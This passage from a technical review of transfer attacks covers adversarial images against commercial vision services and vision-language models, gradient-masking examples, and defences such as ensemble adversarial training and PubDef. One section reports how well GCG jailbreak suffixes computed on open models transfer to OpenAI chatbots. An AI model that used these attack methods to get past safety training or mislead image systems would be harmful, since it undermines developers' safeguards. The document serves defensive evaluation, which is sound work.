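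These rates are a poor guide to attacks through public models. Papernot and colleagues trained their proxies on the target's own answers, which MITRE would class as replication, rather than downloading them. The targets were models that the companies' systems had trained automatically for the researchers' accounts, not the services' general image models. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google product they attacked is trained on each customer's data, whereas Google's ready-made Cloud Vision service had been trained on large amounts of Google's own. Some of the targets were also very simple. In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues didn't know which learning method Amazon or Google used, but inferred from their results that Amazon's was logistic regression, a linear method much simpler than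 a deep network.

Mao and colleagues later tested four ready-made services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun. They altered each of 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes in 180 ways, using different combinations of proxy, training data and attack algorithm, for a total of 36,000 altered photographs. They trained the proxies on roughly 5,000 photographs, either from scratch or starting from a public model already trained on ImageNet.

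It was hard to tell whether an attack had succeeded, because each service returns several labels at once and uses its own vocabulary. For one photograph of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable labels for each class by hand and chose a minimum confidence for each service. They counted a photograph as misclassified if no acceptable label exceeded that minimum.

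On average, Google misclassified 23.2% of the altered photographs, Baidu 19.3%, Amazon 7.1% and Aliyun 6.4%. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the chosen classes and label lists. As they define them, the rates also include any photographs that a service would have misclassified without an attack.

The averages cover the 162 combinations whose proxies were ResNets, a common design of image network, so they describe an attacker who picks one of those at random. An attack that takes a single large step did about seven percentage points better than PGD, perhaps because PGD's repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy. Starting from a public model didn't help in this test. It lowered the misclassification rate by about two points, though the share of photographs to which the service and the proxy gave the same wrong label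 rose by about two points.

Some laboratory findings didn't carry over. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler proxies usually transfer better, but Mao and colleagues found no such rule for network depth, and no architecture that was consistently the best proxy. A defender therefore can't predict from laboratory results which public model will be the most dangerous.

### Attacks on current vision-language models

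Zhao and colleagues measured transfer to much newer systems, using targeted attacks that each involve two pictures. The attacker alters the first, within the perturbation budget, until the public encoders represent it much as they represent the second, then submits the altered picture to the target. The attack succeeds only if another language model judges that the target's answer conveys the content of the second picture, so a merely wrong answer doesn't count.

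With a budget of 16/255 and 100 image pairs, the attack succeeded 60% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the success rates for five models at different budgets in a separate set of tests, and the results with 1,000 pairs.

| Target model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
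| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The attack's success depends heavily on the budget. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet classifiers, it fooled the three GPT-6 models at most a fifth of the time. At 16/255, the changes are sometimes visible. People whom Zhao and colleagues asked to look for signs of tampering identified 42% of the altered pictures at this budget and 27.4% at 8/255. A person checking uploads would therefore miss most altered pictures, and many systems don't have anyone checking.

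The figures are also imprecise. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points. For GPT-6 Luna at 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report 58% in one test and 76% in another, apparently with the same settings. The larger sample is a better guide, and in it the rates for the GPT-6 models range from 52% to 61%.

A successful attack doesn't necessarily give the attacker complete control of the answer. Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter measure, counting how often the answer matched every human-written keyword for the second picture. In the main test, it did so for only 20% of pairs on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. An attacker who needs the target to report one exact detail will fail more often than the headline rates suggest.

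Newer models aren't always harder to fool. The same method succeeded on 67% of pairs with Claude 3.7 and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The GPT-6 models do appear to be a clear improvement over GPT-5, where the method succeeded on 96% to 100% of pairs, depending on how much reasoning the model did. These comparisons are rough because Zhao and colleagues used a different judge and different settings for the older models. More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. The attack succeeded on 98% of pairs with OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images and sometimes detected odd marks in a picture but still described what the attacker wanted.

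Zhang, Bai and colleagues (*Grounding-Driven Attack*, 2026) tried the easier task of causing any wrong description. They used photographs from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned pictures, and never queried the targets while preparing the attack. Because simpler transfer attacks worked less well on commercial models, they used three versions of CLIP at once and randomly transformed the pictures during optimisation. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a judge model rated the attack successful for 80.0% of captions from GPT-4o, 66.8% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% from GPT-5.4.

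The most serious objection to relying on such rates is that transfer is erratic. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an older attack that uses one public encoder at a time never exceeded a 3% success rate on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 89% to 96% on three open models, but Zhao and colleagues got only 1% to 3% when they ran the method on the same three commercial models. Their run may understate the method's success rate, because they had to replace some images that the original researchers hadn't released. Even so, a high rate on open models doesn't guarantee a high rate on commercial ones.

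Zhang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They identified the fifth of a picture that each model relied on most, then measured the overlap between two models as the area they shared divided by the area used by either. Two random selections would score about 0.11. CLIP and SigLIP, another public encoder, scored between 0.10 and 0.16, depending on the version of CLIP. An attack that concentrates on the parts that matter to one encoder may therefore miss those that matter to the target.

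Even when some attacks fail to transfer from a proxy model, the target can still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one method that works and researchers publish the successful ones. If a newer attack succeeded against GPT-6 Astra half the time, the model's owner would gain little from the failure of several older ones.

The difference in goals probably explains much of why these attacks transfer when most image jailbreaks do not. These attacks aim to make the target process an image as if it showed the content of another ordinary picture, which every good image encoder has learned to represent. A jailbreak must make the language model behave in a way that its developer trained it to avoid, and no ordinary picture does that. However, none of these studies tested both goals with the same method and targets.

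### Jailbreak suffixes on commercial chatbots

The best-known gradient attack on text models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It uses an open-weight model to compute a string that, when added to a forbidden request, makes the model more likely to comply. How much GCG matters for closed systems depends on whether these strings also work on commercial chatbots.

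In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well attack strings computed on a proxy model work against two OpenAI models. They computed each string using 20 harmful requests and tested it on a standard set of 200, and a trained classifier judged the answers. With Llama 3 8B as the proxy, a slightly improved version of GCG succeeded on 46.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 5.8% of requests to GPT-4. With Llama 2 7B, the rates were 57.3% and 6.7%.

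The results varied widely from run to run. Over three runs with Llama 3 as the proxy, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points. The attack was unreliable even on the proxy, where it succeeded 31.5% of the time with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. Among open-weight targets, the average success rate ranged from 0.3% on Gemma 7B to 31.5% on Qwen2 7B. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2024 study by Meade and colleagues, that also found gradient-based jailbreaks inconsistent on other models.

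But the transfer was weak partly because of the attack's design. Yang and colleagues argue that GCG imposes unnecessary conditions on the model's reply, which lead to strings that work only on the proxy. With Llama 3 as the proxy, removing those conditions raised the success rate to 72.2% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13.5% on GPT-4. The average over all seven targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

The 13.5% rate is 27 of the 200 requests. That could still be serious for a chatbot's developer, because the same string worked on all 27 and anyone could reuse it. Both OpenAI models are now old, though. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, so these rates don't show how a current chatbot would respond.

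### One submission and the price of failure

If an attack works on the first attempt, the target's owner sees only one ordinary-looking input from one user. Fenaux and colleagues therefore conclude that defending the model itself is the most promising approach.

The objection is that first attempts often fail, and an attacker who has to keep trying becomes easier to notice. How much easier depends on the success rate. Suppose each altered picture succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

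1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Aliyun's average success rate of 6.4%, an attacker needs 11 attempts for a better than even chance of success. At 60%, a single attempt has a better than even chance, and two attempts have an 84% chance. Query-based attacks typically use hundreds of submissions, far more than 11. An owner could cap submissions that low only if honest users rarely sent more than a few inputs.

In practice, attempts aren't independent, because some pictures resist every attack. An attacker who needs to get one particular picture past the target may fail however many versions they send. A spammer with thousands of pictures hardly cares which ones get through, so average success rates describe the spammer's prospects better than those of an attacker with only one picture.

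Failure may also be costly, as in authentication and malware detection. Suppose a success is worth G to the attacker and a failure costs C. Ignoring the cost of preparation, an attempt pays on average if

pG > (1 − p)C, or equivalently G/C > (1 − p)/p

At a success rate of 6.4%, the gain must be almost 15 times the penalty for an attack to be worthwhile. At 60%, it need only be two-thirds of the penalty, and at 97% about 3% of it. A severe penalty therefore deters attackers much less when transfer is reliable, so an owner who depends on deterrence becomes less protected if someone publishes a better attack.

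Many systems impose almost no penalty for a failed attempt. A chatbot that refuses a request usually lets the user try again, and a content filter may do nothing beyond blocking an upload. If anyone can buy a malware scanner and run it offline, attackers can also test their files in private before they risk exposure.

The four premises hold most clearly for general-purpose image and language services with many anonymous users, and are weakest for a system with a private task, proprietary data and a real penalty for each failure.

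### Whether real attackers work this way

Sitawarin and colleagues expect attacks through public models to become the most common threat to security-sensitive systems. Like Fenaux and colleagues, they base their argument on what attackers could do with few resources, not on counts of real incidents. Researchers carried out all the attacks on commercial services described so far in this section.

Criminals may not choose the same methods. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a strong attack takes expertise in both machine learning and the target's field. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) among the critics who consider the usual academic threat models unrealistic. That criticism is mainly about attackers with full access to the target, but it partly applies to transfer attacks, which also require computing gradients. In the phishing case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, the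 people evading the detector made crude edits without computing anything.

This case shows that an owner who prepares only for computed perturbations may overlook cruder changes that are easier to make. Computed attacks are also getting easier, because researchers publish working code and anyone can download the proxies. Neither this single case nor success rates in laboratory tests can establish how often real attackers use computed attacks.

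### Gradient masking

Some defences go further than keeping the parameters secret and try to make the gradients useless even to someone who has the parameters. A model is robust at an input x with correct label y if

T(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Under gradient masking, some change within the budget fools the model, but the gradient of the loss at x gives the attacker no useful direction towards that change. The gradient may be zero, undefined or mostly random noise. The model therefore looks robust to attacks that follow gradients, although its errors are still there.

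A model with a single number as its input can show how this works. Suppose that x = 0.5, the correct label is A, and no change of 0.7 or less alters what the correct label should be. The attacker may therefore submit any number from −0.2 to 1.2. The target computes the score 1,000x and answers A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. It gives label A the probability

1/(1 + e^(−1,000x))

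The target isn't robust, because it gives the wrong answer for every number from −0.2 up to 0. But a white-box attacker who uses PGD won't find these errors. At x = 0.5, the loss is about e^(−500), or roughly 10^(−217). Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which can't represent positive values below about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds both the loss and its gradient to zero. PGD moves x by the step size times the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero. So x stays at 0.5 however many steps PGD takes, and the tester records a successful defence.

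Now suppose the attacker uses a public proxy whose score is 2(x − 0.1). Its decision boundary is at 0.1, while the target's is at 0. At x = 0.5 the proxy's score is 0.8, which gives label A a probability of 69%. The gradient of its loss is −2 × 0.31 = −0.62. Because the gradient is negative, the attacker lowers x, and repeated steps bring it to −0.2, the bottom of the permitted range, where the proxy outputs B. When the attacker submits −0.2 to the target, the target's score is −200, so it also outputs B, with almost complete confidence.

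The target's loss is nearly flat for positive inputs but climbs steeply once x falls below zero, reaching 200 at x = −0.2. The proxy's loss slopes gently all the way, so an attacker who follows its gradient crosses the flat part of the target's loss and reaches the steep part. The linear formula of Demontis and colleagues wrongly predicts that no attack will work here, because it calculates the damage from the target's gradient at the starting point, which is zero.

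The mask in this example adds no protection. A white-box attacker who noticed the problem could mount an adaptive attack by dividing the target's score by 1,000, which would restore a useful gradient without changing any answers. A transfer attacker doesn't need to notice the problem, because a defence on the target doesn't affect the attacker's proxy. For this reason, Papernot and colleagues found that their attack evaded defences proposed by 2016.

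A transfer attack is a useful test for false robustness. A white-box attacker can choose any change within the budget, including the one a transfer attacker would submit. So the target's accuracy under the best possible white-box attack can't be higher than its accuracy under any transfer attack on the same inputs with the same budget. If a tester measures 70% adversarial accuracy under PGD and 40% under a transfer attack, the true worst-case accuracy is at most 40%, and PGD has missed many errors. Gradient masking is a likely cause, but the tester may also have run PGD badly, for example with too few steps.

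A transfer attack can show that the target is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because the attack may fail only because the proxy is a poor match. In the example, a proxy with the score 2(1 − x) also labels 0.5 correctly, but it makes its errors above 1. An attack on it would raise x to 1.2, which the target labels correctly. A careful tester therefore tries transfer attacks from several different proxies along with white-box attacks, and counts an input as safe only if all of them fail.

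## Training the target on attacks made from public models

Standard adversarial training uses attacks computed on the target. A transfer attacker computes them on a proxy, so a defender can download public models, compute adversarial examples on them, and train the target to classify those examples correctly.

Ensemble adversarial training used this idea in 2017, but later attacks have overcome it. PubDef, from 2023, did much better in its developers' tests, but other researchers seem to have tested it little, if at all.

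### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training was developed to fix an earlier defence. Kurakin and colleagues had trained an ImageNet classifier on single-step attacks, which change every colour value by the full budget at once and take far less computation than PGD. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found that gradient masking made this classifier seem more robust than it was. A white-box single-step attack made it mislabel 26.6% of pictures, but the same attack computed on a different, undefended network made it mislabel 36.3%.

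The fault lay in the training objective. In its simplest form, the single-step attack is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(T_θ(x), y))

and the defender chooses the parameters θ to minimise the average of L(T_θ(x_adv), y). These parameters affect both how the model classifies the altered picture and how the attack alters it. Training can lower the loss by making the model classify strong attacks correctly, but it can also do so by distorting the gradient near each picture, so that the attacks become weak. Tramèr and colleagues found signs of such distortion. In an ordinary Inception v3 network, single-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13. In the adversarially trained version, it was 0.02.

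Their solution was to compute most of the attacks on fixed models that they had not trained alongside the target. If S is one of these models, the attack becomes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(S(x), y))

When a fixed public model produces the adversarial example x_adv, the target's parameters θ have no effect on it, so training the target can't weaken the attack. For each batch of images, Tramèr and colleagues chose at random between the model in training and two or three fixed models, and replaced half the images with adversarial examples made from the chosen model. A defender can compute the fixed models' gradients in advance, so the average batch takes less computation than in ordinary adversarial training.

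The tests used five attack algorithms run on three other networks, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 network had 80.4% clean accuracy and 55.6% accuracy under the most damaging attack. Single-step adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 65.5%, and ensemble adversarial training raised it to 73.0%, with a clean accuracy of 79.8%.

The same network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. On average, it classified 95.3% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The winner of the final round used a new way of removing noise from pictures. It also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry, which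 randomly altered each picture before passing it to the published network, never fell below 53.6%.

The network had little resistance to multi-step white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that this weakness would help an attacker without access to the network only if multi-step attacks transferred reliably, and in their tests single-step attacks transferred better. They also proved a bound on the error a future transfer attack could cause, provided the attack isn't much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

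### How later attacks overcame it

Transfer attacks have become much stronger. In 2017, a single-step attack computed on Inception v3 made Inception v4 mislabel 39.2% of pictures. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, used the same two architectures and almost the same perturbation budget, and fooled Inception v4 96.4% of the time. Their attack takes ten steps, each averaging the gradient over 21 randomly stretched and tilted copies of the picture. A perturbation that works on all the copies depends less on the peculiarities of one proxy.

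With Inception v3 as its only proxy, this attack succeeded 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% of the time against three published models that had undergone ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues had used an Inception v3 network in training all three, so the training covered this kind of proxy but not this attack algorithm. The attack succeeded only 43.0% of the time against a model with standard adversarial training.

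Older algorithms can do as well if the attacker uses more proxies. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that tested jailbreak suffixes on OpenAI's models) attacked two of the same three models. With four public proxies, a 2018 algorithm that adds momentum to PGD succeeded 78.3% and 69.1% of the time against the two models. With twenty, it succeeded 97.2% and 95.2% of the time. Picking four of the twenty at random for each step avoids most of the extra computation, and the attack still succeeded 93.6% and 89.6% of the time.

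All these attacks used a budget of 16/255, four times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that changes this large can lower accuracy simply by damaging the picture, even if the proxy and the target share no weakness. They ran seven attacks from a single ResNet-50 proxy on undefended classifiers. The average success rate of the best attack fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255.

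Ensemble adversarial training may therefore still help against small perturbations. But Tramèr and colleagues reported its robustness at 16/256, almost exactly the budget at which the later attacks succeeded, so the failure still counts against the defense.

### PubDef as a game

Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for a threat model called TAPM, in which the attacker chooses a public model as a proxy and an attack algorithm. With s public models and a algorithms, there are s × a possible attacks. The researchers treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a model, and the defender's payoff is that model's accuracy on the attacked pictures.

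In the simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate model against each attack. Suppose there are two attacks and two defended models, T₁ and T₂, with these invented accuracies:

| Defended model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 90% | 60% |
| T₂ | 50% | 90% |

A defender who always uses T₁ can count on only 60%, because the attacker will choose attack 2. Always using T₂ guarantees only 50%. The defender does better by choosing a model at random for each input, so that the attacker can't know which one will receive it. If the defender uses T₁ with probability p, the expected accuracies are

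against attack 1: 90p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 40p

against attack 2: 60p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 30p

The attacker will pick the attack that gives the lower expected accuracy, so the defender should make the two accuracies equal. Setting 50 + 40p = 90 − 30p gives p = 4/7. Using T₁ with probability 4/7 and T₂ with probability 3/7 guarantees an expected accuracy of 50 + 160/7, or about 72.9%, and no other mixture guarantees more. The attacker can keep expected accuracy from exceeding this figure by using attack 1 with probability 3/7 and attack 2 with probability 4/7. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one.

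Sitawarin and colleagues computed this game with real models. The attacker chose among PGD attacks from four public models, and the defender chose among four models, each trained against one of those attacks. The best mixture of the four defended models achieved an accuracy of 73.0%.

They then trained a single model on all four attacks, weighted equally. Its accuracies against the four were 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%, so even the lowest was 17 percentage points above the accuracy the mixture guaranteed.

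A single model can do this well because mixing models only averages their accuracies. In the invented example, every mixture lies on the straight line between (90, 60) and (50, 90), and the best guarantee is at (72.9, 72.9). Accuracy suffers when a picture from attack 2 goes to T₁, which never trained on that attack, and no value of p prevents such mismatches for both attacks. A model trained on both attacks isn't confined to the line. If learning to resist one attack doesn't interfere with resisting the other, its accuracies might be something like (88, 88). The two kinds of training could conflict, so only an experiment can settle whether this works, but training on these four attacks evidently caused little conflict.

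Letting the defender choose any parameters makes the game much harder to solve. Von Neumann's theorem no longer applies, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium. PubDef therefore uses rules of thumb based on the game instead of solving it.

### The loss function and the choice of proxies

PubDef trains one model by choosing θ to minimise the average over the training data of

L(T_θ(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ L(T_θ(x_adv,i), y)

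The first term keeps the model accurate on unaltered pictures. In the sum, x_adv,i is the picture altered by attack i, and πᵢ is the weight the defender gives that attack. The weights add up to one.

PubDef's altered pictures don't depend on θ, unlike the attacks in standard adversarial training, so the defender can make them once before training begins. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data with PubDef, including the time to prepare the attacks, take about as long as 26 passes of standard adversarial training. They made four randomised versions of each altered picture for each proxy. Making only one saves more time, and it lowered adversarial accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet.

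They tried six ways of weighting the attacks. On the CIFAR datasets, picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate. On ImageNet it reached only 58.6% adversarial accuracy, and the best method was to give more weight to attacks that had recently caused higher losses. This method keeps a running average μᵢ of the loss from each attack and sets

πᵢ = μᵢ / Σⱼ μⱼ

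If one attack has a running average of 0.9 and another 0.3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Weighting the attacks this way gave 63.0% on ImageNet, compared with 62.3% for equal weights. The 62% in the paper's abstract is the result for equal weights.

The choice of proxies matters more than the weights. PubDef uses one proxy for each of four ways of training a public model:

- ordinary training;
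- adversarial training that limits the change to each colour value;
- adversarial training that limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures;
- training to withstand corruptions such as noise and blur.

Sitawarin and colleagues used three proxies each for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet because they found few public models with distance-limited training for either dataset.

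On CIFAR-10, PubDef reached 88.6% adversarial accuracy with all four proxies. Accuracy fell to 83.4% without the ordinary model, 80.6% without the model trained on colour-value limits, 60.1% without the model trained on distance limits, and 56.9% without the corruption-resistant model. A model trained only on attacks from the distance-limited proxy was over 80% accurate against attacks from models trained on colour-value limits, but training on attacks from a colour-value proxy gave little protection against attacks from distance-limited models.

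Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised adversarial accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. The choice of the four models matters more. When Sitawarin and colleagues picked one model at random from each type, adversarial accuracy averaged 77.3%. When they picked four at random without making sure that every type was present, it averaged 62.9%, lower than with standard adversarial training.

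To choose better proxies, the defender starts with the most robust public model of each type and any ordinary model. The defender then measures accuracy under attacks from every public model and replaces a chosen proxy if attacks from another model of the same type lower accuracy more. This led to one replacement each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

### Results against 264 attacks

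The test used 24 proxies, half with ordinary training and half with some form of robust training. Pairing each proxy with 11 attack algorithms gave 264 attacks for each dataset. The table gives each target's clean accuracy and its adversarial accuracy under the most damaging attack. The standard adversarial training row is for the most robust published model with PubDef's architecture.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
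|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on ImageNet and 5.3 on CIFAR-100, while standard adversarial training lowers it by 11 to 17 points. On ImageNet, PubDef is as accurate under attack as the adversarially trained model is on unaltered images. DVERGE and TRS, which combine several models, reached only 59.6% and 66.7% on CIFAR-10, even with adversarial training.

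The figures for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be too low, though. The ImageNet baseline is a ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues (2020), and the 24 ImageNet proxies include a ResNet-50 from the same work. The CIFAR-100 proxies also appear to include the CIFAR-100 baseline. Sitawarin and colleagues don't mention leaving these models out when they attacked the baselines. If they used these models as proxies, the worst attack on each baseline was probably a white-box attack on the baseline itself, which TAPM doesn't allow.

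*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a much better result for this kind of training. At a budget of 4/255, the transfer attack LGV succeeded 87.39% of the time without a defence but only 2.17% against a defence by Salman and colleagues. Using adversarially trained proxies raised the success rate by an average of 6.49 points across attacks and targets. Success rates of this size would leave the ImageNet baseline with accuracy nearer 60% than 36%. The worst of 264 attacks would probably lower it further, but it's doubtful that PubDef really leads by 27 points under attack on ImageNet.

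PubDef's 15.6-point lead in clean accuracy there doesn't depend on the attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline isn't among the proxies, its 19.8-point lead under attack looks sound.

### Attacks that were not part of the training

On CIFAR-10, PubDef trained on PGD attacks from four proxies, so 260 of the 264 test attacks were new to the model. Its accuracy was 90.3% against the worst attack used in training and 88.6% against the worst attack overall. On CIFAR-100, the two figures were 52.6% and 50.8%. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 70.6% to 63.0%. The most damaging attack there combined several techniques for improving transfer, and its proxy was a public ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the target.

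Surprisingly, training on four attacks prepares a model for 260 others. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a few of the possible directions, much as Tramèr and colleagues proposed in earlier work on adversarial subspaces. A white-box attacker can choose any point within the perturbation budget, whereas 264 attacks on an image produce at most 264 points. If these points lie close together, learning to resist a few of them also protects against the rest.

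Their measurements only partly support this. Perturbations from different models with the same type of adversarial training had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24, far above the roughly 0.018 expected by chance. For three sample pictures, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation among these perturbations. But perturbations from ordinary models, which made up half the proxies, had an average similarity of only 0.04. Closeness therefore doesn't explain why PubDef also resists attacks from ordinary models it never trained on.

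The defender also had some knowledge of the attacks. Checking the proxies meant running attacks from every public model, and the results changed the selection on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. TAPM permits this because it assumes that the defender knows the public models, but the check makes the results on those two datasets weaker evidence about models published later. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence because the check didn't change the selection there.

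An attacker can also combine proxies. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four public models and ran all 11 attack algorithms on each group. On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy against the best of these attacks was 91.7%, so they did less damage than the best attack from a single proxy. Four proxies may be too few for a fair test, because in experiments by Yang and colleagues, going from four to twenty turned a moderately successful attack on ensemble adversarial training into one that rarely failed.

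### White-box and query-based attacks

An attacker who obtains the parameters of a PubDef model can reduce its accuracy to 0% by running PGD with enough steps. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend PubDef only where the owner can keep the parameters secret. This rules out models that run on users' devices, because attackers can extract the parameters from the software.

They rely on other measures to stop query-based attacks, and tested one that adds random noise to each input. The attacker used the Square attack, which reads the target's confidence scores, and sent 1,000 queries. These are the results on CIFAR-10 without noise and with the stronger of two noise levels:

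| Defence | Clean | After 1,000 queries | Clean, with noise | After 1,000 queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.2% | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 67.3% | 85.0% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 8.8% | 88.9% | 79.8% |

PubDef without noise falls to 8.8%, and with noise it does slightly better than standard adversarial training. Most of the improvement comes from the noise, which raises even an undefended model from 0.2% to 66.2%. The noise also lowers PubDef's clean accuracy by more than seven points, shrinking its lead over standard adversarial training from about 11 points to four. An attacker who knew about the noise could send each picture several times and average the scores, though this would take more queries and be easier to notice.

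On ImageNet, where Sitawarin and colleagues report results only without noise, PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries was 32.3%. Standard adversarial training kept 57.6%.

Hiding the confidence scores also helps. In a CIFAR-10 test where the attacker saw only labels, the perturbations it found after 1,000 queries averaged about 12/255 against PubDef, which is larger than the usual budget of 8/255. The average was 7/255 against an undefended model and 39/255 against the adversarially trained one. An owner who chooses PubDef for its clean accuracy therefore depends much more on limiting and monitoring queries than one who uses adversarial training.

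### Attackers who train their own proxy

TAPM assumes that the attacker cannot train a model. In *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (2023), a summary on their research group's website, its developers Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues call this a "weaker" threat model than the standard one for transfer attacks. They concede in the paper that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private proxy and might get past the defence.

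They trained one of the CIFAR-10 proxies and four of the CIFAR-100 proxies themselves, because some suitable public models were hard to find. PubDef's worst-case accuracies include attacks from these models. This is slight evidence that training an ordinary proxy in private isn't enough to defeat PubDef, at least when the attacker uses the same 11 algorithms.

A proxy trained with PubDef would be a more serious threat. The code is public, so an attacker with suitable training data could build one, and a white-box attack on it would almost always succeed. Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks computed on defended proxies work better, on average, against defended targets than attacks computed on undefended ones. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test a proxy trained with PubDef. If anyone released such a model, attackers who can't train their own could use it too, and other owners who use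 PubDef would need to add it to their training proxies.

PubDef was also trained and tested only on attacks that limit the change to each colour value, not on cruder edits such as cropping or blurring.

### The lack of independent tests

No other team seems to have published a test of PubDef. Liu et al. and Yang et al. tried newer attacks on defended classifiers, but neither team included PubDef. Djilani et al. took their defences from RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by their resistance to white-box attacks, so PubDef would come last on such a list however well it resisted transfer attacks.

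All 11 algorithms that Sitawarin and colleagues used date from 2022 or earlier. They are a harder test than the mostly single-step attacks that Tramèr and colleagues found strongest in 2017, and PubDef's resistance to ten algorithms absent from its training is an advantage over the older defence, ensemble adversarial training. But that defence also did well against the attacks of its time, and later failed against a new algorithm run on a familiar proxy. The most useful test would run current attacks on PubDef at 4/255, with twenty or more public proxies and at least one private proxy trained with PubDef's own code.

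## Ensembles of dissimilar models

PubDef trains one model to resist transferred attacks. A defender can instead run several models on each input and combine their answers, so that an attack has to fool more than one of them. Researchers call such a group an ensemble, but they also use the word for a group of proxies that an attacker attacks together to improve transfer. Below, "defensive ensemble" refers to the first kind, "members" to the models in it, and "proxy ensemble" to the second kind.

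### When a vote helps

Suppose three members vote on each picture, and an attack fools each member on 30% of the pictures. The attack succeeds if at least two members are wrong, because the correct label then has no majority. If the members fail independently, the probability of this is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

or 21.6%. If all three fail on the same pictures, the attack succeeds 30% of the time, and the two extra models have gained the defender nothing.

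How often an attack wins a majority vote depends on how the models' failures overlap. In an ensemble of three models, each might be fooled by 30% of the attack pictures. If no picture fools more than one model, the attack never wins the vote, even though 90% of the pictures fool some model. If both models in each pair are fooled by a separate 15% of the pictures, the attack wins on 45%.

A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if all three members agree, and otherwise to withhold it or ask a person. An attack must then get the same wrong answer from all three. If the members fail independently, it succeeds at most 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, and less if they give different wrong labels. If they fail on the same inputs with the same wrong labels, it still succeeds 30% of the time. The rule also rejects some unaltered pictures. If each member is right on 95% of them and their errors are independent,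 all three agree on the right answer for only 86%.

Voting can't rescue weak members. If an attack fools each one 70% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time. In practice most researchers average the members' probabilities instead of counting votes, which lets one confident member overrule the others. With two possible labels, if two members give the correct one 60% and the third gives it 1%, the average is about 40% and the ensemble is wrong. (An owner could also pick one member at random for each input, which is a randomised defence.)

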